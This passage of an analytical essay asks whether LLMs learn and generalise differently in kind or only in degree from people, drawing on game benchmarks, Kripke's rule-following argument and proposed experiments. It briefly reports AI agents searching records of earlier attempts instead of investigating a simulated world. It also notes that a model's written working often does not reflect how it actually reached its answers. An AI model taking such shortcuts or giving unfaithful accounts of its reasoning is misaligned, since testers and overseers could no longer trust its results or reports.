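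Knowledge of a public game is also easy to pass on. On a leaderboard run by Agno, another maker of such software, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after starting from GPT-5.6 Sol's notes, so it did not have to discover everything itself.

The foundation tried to make the hidden games different from the public ones and from each other. It considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Skill at the public games doesn't necessarily carry over to others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers who built the harness had not seen either game.

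Hiding the games does not rule out practice on similar ones. A developer could generate millions of small grid games with unexplained rules and train a model until it was good at exploring them. The foundation calls this overfitting to the domain, and tries to limit its effect by testing only models that were not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. But outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training tasks, so they cannot tell how much Astra practised on similar games. Testing also carries a small risk of leaks, because the foundation has to send the semi-private games to the developers' servers.

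A model prepared in this way would still be learning, because it would have to work out what the keys do in each new game. But the preparation would mean that its skill at exploring small games might not extend to, say, finding out how a new office works.

### Games on sale in a shop

Early in 2026, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reported on a paper by Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues. They argued that an LLM playing a game it has not seen faces "almost certain failure". Programs such as those that mastered Atari games had practised each game a vast number of times, and even small changes to a game could make them fail. The researchers said people learn new games faster because designers build games around human common sense.

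The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March fitted this claim well, but later results do not. Besides Astra's scores, OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, and the web is full of advice about the original, so the win is less impressive than it sounds. Even so, "almost certain failure" no longer describes how the best models do on unfamiliar games.

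Togelius and colleagues proposed a much harder test than ARC-AGI-3. A single model would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no prior training on any of them and in about the time a person needs. ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to act, follow fixed rules and end when the player wins, while many of the popular games run in real time and some, like Red Dead Redemption, have no single goal. An LLM's training data would include guides to most of these games, so a fair test would need new releases.

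### Discovery without pictures

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) designed *DiG-bench* to test learning separately from visual perception. They wrote 70 games in which each observation is a short text, usually a single line, and kept 49 of them private. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, but here the player can make extra moves without penalty, up to a limit, and many games include a sandbox for experiments.

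In one game, the player learns to build a bridge and then meets a barrier three cells wide, too wide for the bridge. The player can discover by experimenting in the sandbox that standing on the symbol ~ makes a bridge three times as long. The level in the main game is no longer winnable at that point, so the player has to let it run out, carry the ~ to the barrier on the next attempt and build the bridge from there.

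Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion weights, won one. When the researchers told Gemini the rules and the goal of each game, but no strategy, it won 69. So Gemini had failed at most of the games because it could not discover how they worked.

Battleday and colleagues also turned five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.40% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. This suggests that much of its difficulty came from reading the picture, although the text version may also have made the rules more obvious. Their harness also let Gemini keep its reasoning from turn to turn, which the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did not do at the time.

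The ARC Prize Foundation disputes that perception holds models back, because some harnesses let them solve ARC-AGI-3 games from the same frames. But the harness in its main example also let the model write Python to extract information from earlier frames, which may have aided its perception.

Models still did badly on the 20 hardest games. Together, the models in the basic harness won nine. Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5 and had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better on these than Opus 5 did by itself, so whatever its harness added on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over. However, the researchers had sorted the games by how hard models found them, which partly explains the low scores on the hardest tiers.

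The human results are harder to interpret. At least one person won each game on the first attempt, but many players came from puzzle-solving communities, some spent more than an hour on a game, and the study does not report how often people failed. On levels that both people and Gemini won, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini 46. This matches ARC Prize's observation that models that understand a game need about as many actions as people. The tests ended in August, before Astra's release.

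### What survives of premise 6

Some LLMs can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. Astra learned hidden games within a session, usually in fewer actions than the human baseline, and Opus 5 discovered the rules of most of the text games. Both models learned in context, so what they learned is gone in the next session unless software saves it.

A narrower claim about new methods of discovery has more support. In August, even the strongest model failed to win at least a fifth of the text games in the basic harness, and games with fixed rules are easier than most of what an engineer or a doctor has to learn at work. These failures may not last, since Opus 5 won almost three times as many games as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about one generation older.

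The other surviving claim is about preparation. If Astra practised on a million generated games, Chollet's formula would put that practice in the denominator, and its fast learning would look much less remarkable. The human testers in San Francisco were prepared too, because they had handled objects since infancy and most had probably played video games. We can't say which side learns more efficiently without knowing how much of each game's solution each already had, and nobody has measured that for either. Premise 6 then adds little to premise 3, because a model that can learn a game in a few dozen moves may have needed far more preparation than a human childhood provides.

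## What evidence would tell kind from degree

No experiment can completely settle how well a model or a person generalises. Either could win fifty unfamiliar games and still fail at the fifty-first, and adding more games would not remove that possibility.

### Plus and quus

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a sceptical argument that he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you may always have meant a different operation, which Kripke called quus:

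x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

*Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* defines "quus" as a function that gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Your past answers then fit quus as well as they fit plus, so nothing in them makes 125 a better answer to 68 + 57 than 5.

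*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to LLMs, with the training data in place of your past sums. Testing the model on new cases does not remove the problem, because the test adds only a finite number of cases, and some other version of quus will agree with plus on all of those too. A model could add correctly up to twenty digits and still follow a rule that gives wrong answers at twenty-one.

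Kripke's example was a person, however, and everyone has done only a finite number of sums. Saying that you learned to add column by column and carry doesn't solve the problem, because you have carried only a finite number of times too. Kripke's answer was that a community decides what counts as correct, so if you said 5, other people would correct you. Barman and colleagues think this answer suits people better than models, since a speaker lives among people who keep correcting her, while a model in a test faces a fixed list of answers. But this difference comes mostly from the tests, because users and developers correct models too. The paper also accepts that a community's corrections establish which answer is right but don't explain the ability that produces it. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that LLMs differ in kind from people.

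Scientists rule out only the plausible alternatives to a theory. Nobody suspects that a schoolteacher is computing quus, a rule that matches addition only for numbers below some limit. But some alternatives are plausible for an LLM, such as a method of adding that works only for numbers of a familiar length. A good test is one that the LLM would pass if it had learned the general rule and fail if it had learned one of the plausible alternatives.

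Barman and colleagues propose testing two abilities, abstraction and recursion. Abstraction means replacing particular values with variables. For example, if a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, the model should write her income as (a − b − c) × d. It must then apply this formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Recursion means repeatedly applying a step to its own result, as we do when we add long numbers column by column.

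Testing abstraction separately revealed a difference between two models that their ordinary scores did not show. On 214 pairs of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 8 billion weights solved 91.6% and 90.2% directly. When they had to write a formula for one problem and apply it to its partner, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. The prompt listed the variables, though, so the models did not have to decide what to abstract. Many people who can solve such problems would also struggle to write the formula. Even if a model passed these tests, a sceptic could still object that it had passed only a finite number of cases.

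### Learning curves on the same new material

The most direct test of the resource criterion would be to teach people and models of several sizes the same new subject, and count the examples each needs. Suppose the subject is finding faults in an imaginary machine. People, a small model and a model 100 times larger study solved cases until they reach each of three levels of accuracy. This table shows three ways the experiment could turn out, using invented numbers.

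| Accuracy | Cases people need | Pattern A, small model → large | Pattern B, small model → large | Pattern C, small model → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 → 200 | 2,000 → 1,900 | 2,000 → 200 |
| 90% | 60 | 6,000 → 600 | 18,000 → 17,400 | 18,000 → 6,000 |
| 97% | 150 | 15,000 → 1,500 | 150,000 → 147,000 | 150,000 → 135,000 |

In pattern A, the small model needs 100 times as many cases as people do at every level, and the large model needs 10 times as many. If that trend continued, another hundredfold increase in size would reduce the number of cases to what people need, so the difference would be one of degree.

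In pattern B, the small model's ratio grows from 100 at the easiest level to 1,000 at the hardest. Size makes almost no difference, since the large model needs only 2% fewer cases than the small one to reach 97%. If every further hundredfold increase in size reduced the number of cases by another 2%, it would take about 34 increases to halve it, and nobody could build a model that large. People's curve is steeper, as in the earlier mole example. Someone who believes in a difference in kind should expect something like pattern B.

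Pattern C would be the hardest to interpret because larger models solve the easy part of the problem but barely improve on the hard part. People on both sides could cite this as support until someone tested even larger models.

The models would need the same pretraining data, or the larger one might do better simply because it had seen more. The subject also has to be new to everyone. *Why Low-Sample, High-Quality Learning Is the Key to Real AI-for-Science*, a blog post by a microscopy researcher, gives anecdotal evidence of how hard this is. The researcher's friends wanted to find out whether a model could learn new physics, but it gave plausible answers before they had taught it anything, so they had no clean baseline. An invented subject with definite answers would avoid most of this difficulty.

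Part of the experiment has already been done. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a rule from a few examples and a second model use the rule to answer questions. The second model stayed the same throughout. On unfamiliar kinds of task, accuracy rose from 12% when the rule-writing model had 1.7 billion weights to 57% when it had 32 billion. But a model with 4 billion weights reached 62% after training specifically in writing such rules. So researchers who varied only size could mistake a lack of suitable practice for a permanent limit. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy for a given set of examples and tested no people, so their results do not give the ratio in the table.

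### Transfer at graded distances

Another experiment would teach people and models one skill, then test them on several other tasks that the researchers had ranked beforehand by their distance from that skill. The researchers could use Barnett and Ceci's dimensions to vary the tasks, changing first the form, then the field, then both. Control groups of people and models would practise something unrelated.

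If the difference is one of degree, the models' transfer ratio should fall with distance roughly as people's does. It might be lower at every distance, but larger or more broadly trained models should come closer to the human curve. If the difference is one of kind, the models' ratio should drop to about zero at a distance where people still benefit, and stay there in larger models.

Unfamiliar commands can hide a useful skill, as in Xi's experiments, so each learner should get a few minutes to learn the commands before scoring begins. Researchers could allow for different starting levels by dividing the gain from transfer on each new task by the gain from training on that task directly. If transfer adds 10 points and direct training adds 40, the result is 25%, whether the learner is a person or a model.

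Barman and colleagues gave ten models a recursive rule for addition, with a step for each digit, and varied distance along one dimension by making the numbers longer while keeping the rule the same. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3 32B, and from 82% to 0% for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers expect a learner that has a rule to lose accuracy gradually, and they take sharp falls as a sign that models have not learned it.

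Longer sums also give any learner more chances to slip. If the chance of a slip is the same at each digit, then

accuracy at 35 digits = (accuracy at 5 digits)^7

This predicts 48% for Qwen and 25% for Llama. Qwen's actual 39% is not far below the prediction, so ordinary slips could explain most of its decline. Llama's 0% is much worse than slips would produce, which suggests that its method stops working on long numbers. Nobody gave people the same task. A person writing out every step of a 35-digit addition would also make mistakes, and we would need to know how human accuracy falls as the numbers get longer to judge whether Qwen's decline is unusual.

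### Learning a second field

Researchers could test whether learning one field makes the next one faster to learn by inventing two related subjects, such as the port law and the railway law of an imaginary country. Half the people, chosen at random, and half the copies of a model would master port law first, while the others spent the same effort on something unrelated. All of them would then learn railway law, and the researchers would compare how much practice each group needed to reach a set score.

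The result for each kind of learner is the percentage of practice that port law saved. Nobody knows how many training examples equal an hour of a person's time, but 30% fewer examples can be compared with 30% fewer hours.

People who see a difference of degree should expect models to save something too, and models with broader training to save more. People who see a difference in kind should expect human learners to save a lot, perhaps more with each further field, and models of any size to save almost nothing.

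A saving near zero could also mean that the model had nothing left to gain from studying port law first. If it was trained on texts about hundreds of real legal systems, it might learn railway law from a handful of examples without that preparation. The researchers should therefore report how fast the control group learned, as well as the saving. They should also test port law again at the end, since a model may have lost its knowledge of port law while learning railway law.

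### Rediscovering relativity

A model cannot have memorised a discovery that nobody had made when its training data ended. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a test based on this idea in July 2025 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Developers would train a system on everything written up to 1900 and see whether it could come up with special and general relativity, as Einstein did. By February 2026 he had moved the cut-off to 1911 and asked only for general relativity, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The later version is easier because the model could read Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity.

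Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that models would fail because they have no mechanism for abduction, which means proposing a new explanation, though they are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly getting better at formal proof. General relativity is his main example because Einstein had very little data to find a pattern in. If Zahavy is right, training on more old text would make no difference. Someone who sees a difference of degree should expect larger models to get closer, perhaps by first making smaller discoveries from the same period.

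Success would be strong evidence against a difference in kind, but failure would be much weaker evidence for one, because nearly all the physicists of the time failed too. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the ether's effects. A model that reached Lorentz's answer would have matched one of the best physicists of the time. The test would be more informative if it covered a range of discoveries, including some, like natural selection, that more than one person made independently.

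Several groups have trained models on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present their own, the largest they knew of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931. They also trained a second model with the same design on modern web text, to separate the effects of the text's date from those of the model's size. The old-text model did worse on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

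Their work shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency leaked into an earlier version, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany leaked into the larger one. Modern text-recognition software sometimes inserted modern facts into the old pages. Older software makes so many errors that, for the same computing power, training on its transcriptions gives a model only 30% of the benefit of training on human ones. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to grade the chat version's answers during training, which could also introduce modern ideas.

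The team also tried a simpler test. They gave a few example Python programs to models trained on pre-1931 text and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that moved each letter five places along the alphabet, a model wrote the function to undo it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size. A person from 1930 with only a few examples and no computer would probably struggle too, but nobody can test this.

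*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model that comes closer to Hassabis's test. The model was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then with RL on experimental results that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation. But someone who knew the later physics had chosen those experiments and rewarded the model for working out why the old physics failed. This help resembles the hint in the radiation problem, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to identify the important anomalies herself.

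The shortage of old text is a more basic obstacle. Levine's model was trained on roughly 40 to 400 times less data than Patel estimates for the leading models. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, but an earlier cut-off would leave less. If a model trained on all the surviving text failed, we could not tell whether it needed more text or a different way of learning, and the resource criterion depends on that distinction.

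A model trained on old text also cannot run an experiment. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving it a team of experts as research assistants. The model could ask for an experiment's result, and the team would supply it if people at the time had the data or could have obtained them. This is a sensible addition, although the experts would know the right answer and would have to avoid revealing it.

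Other tests avoid old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates known discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology. This allows current models to be tested, but a model may still recognise the discovery. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested using a discovery too recent for the model to know, though each such discovery works only until the next round of training. ARIA (2026), a British agency that funds research, uses simulated worlds with made-up rules, which no text can reveal. In early runs, AI agents that could see the records of previous attempts sometimes searched those instead of investigating the world. For one of its two tests, ARIA reports each model's best result from three runs in each world, so a fair comparison would also give people three independent attempts.

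### Old and new cases inside the model

Researchers can also test whether a learner handles familiar and unfamiliar cases differently. They could find the components a model uses to add short numbers, disable or alter them, and see how its answers change for both short numbers and numbers longer than any in its training. If both sets of answers change in the same way, the model probably uses one mechanism for both. If only the answers to short sums change, the model probably has a separate method for familiar cases, such as stored results.

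A shared mechanism would favour a difference of degree, especially if it became more common with more varied training, as it did in Li and Webb's small networks. Separate methods that persisted in larger and more broadly trained models would favour a difference in kind, provided that people used a single method where the models used separate ones. Scientists cannot edit a person's brain as they can edit a model, but they can test both by changing a rule and seeing which answers change with it. Suppose two children are told that the symbol 7 now stands for eight. The child who knows the column method can adjust sums she has never seen, while the child who memorised flash cards has to relearn every card with a 7 on it.

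Researchers would also need to disable other components for comparison, as Yang and colleagues did with Llama. If nothing changes, the researchers may have missed the relevant component.

Reading a model's written working is easier but less reliable. In Barman's test of recursion, Qwen3 32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 had every step correct. In the other 66, the model must have reached the answer some way other than by the steps it wrote down. People also do this when they see the answer first and then fill in the working to satisfy a teacher.

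Wang and colleagues tested whether a rule written by a model depended on any single example. They removed one of three examples, had the model write the rule again, and measured how much its meaning changed. The average change fell from 0.325 before their training to 0.087 after it, which they interpret as a sign that the model had learned to draw on all the examples together. A vaguer rule would also change less, but the trained model's rules led to more correct answers, so vagueness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The measure applies only to the text of the rule, not to what happens inside the model when it answers without writing one.

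Evidence about mechanisms is also the best available reply to Kripke's sceptic. If a model contains a mechanism that carries digits from one column to the next, we have some reason to expect it to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A list of sums it has got right does not give us that reason. The sceptic can answer that any physical mechanism might break down on the next sum, but that is equally true of brains.

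### Why existing studies fall short

Nobody has run any of these experiments in full, partly because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the models at the centre of the dispute. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. But the OLMo model scored 0% on the hardest version of Barman's test with formulas, which used much larger and more awkward numbers. Results for a model that scores so low may not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

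Published tests also become less informative once developers train for them, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles. For these experiments, researchers would have to invent new subjects, keep them private and use them only once. This is expensive and makes the results hard for others to check. One solution would be to publish the method for generating subjects and let each team produce its own.

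The existing studies, such as Han and McClelland's and the ARC Prize Foundation's, seldom test experts. Their participants are reasonable for studying how people learn in general, but Sutskever's claim is partly about people who are very good at something. Experts can only show their advantage in or near their own field, where a model has usually read the textbooks. A study using a new type of medical scanner could avoid this problem. If radiologists learned to read its images before anyone published any, the images would be new to both the radiologists and the model, but the radiologists could still use what they knew about anatomy and disease.

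Most of the human experiments also lasted a few hours at most, while a model's training can run for months. S.F. practised for far longer, but he was one person learning one narrow skill. Longer studies could use the scans that trainee radiologists read, which hospitals already keep along with the trainees' reports and their supervisors' corrections. Researchers could give a model the same scans and corrections in the same order, and test both the model and the trainees every few months on cases from a hospital that neither had seen.
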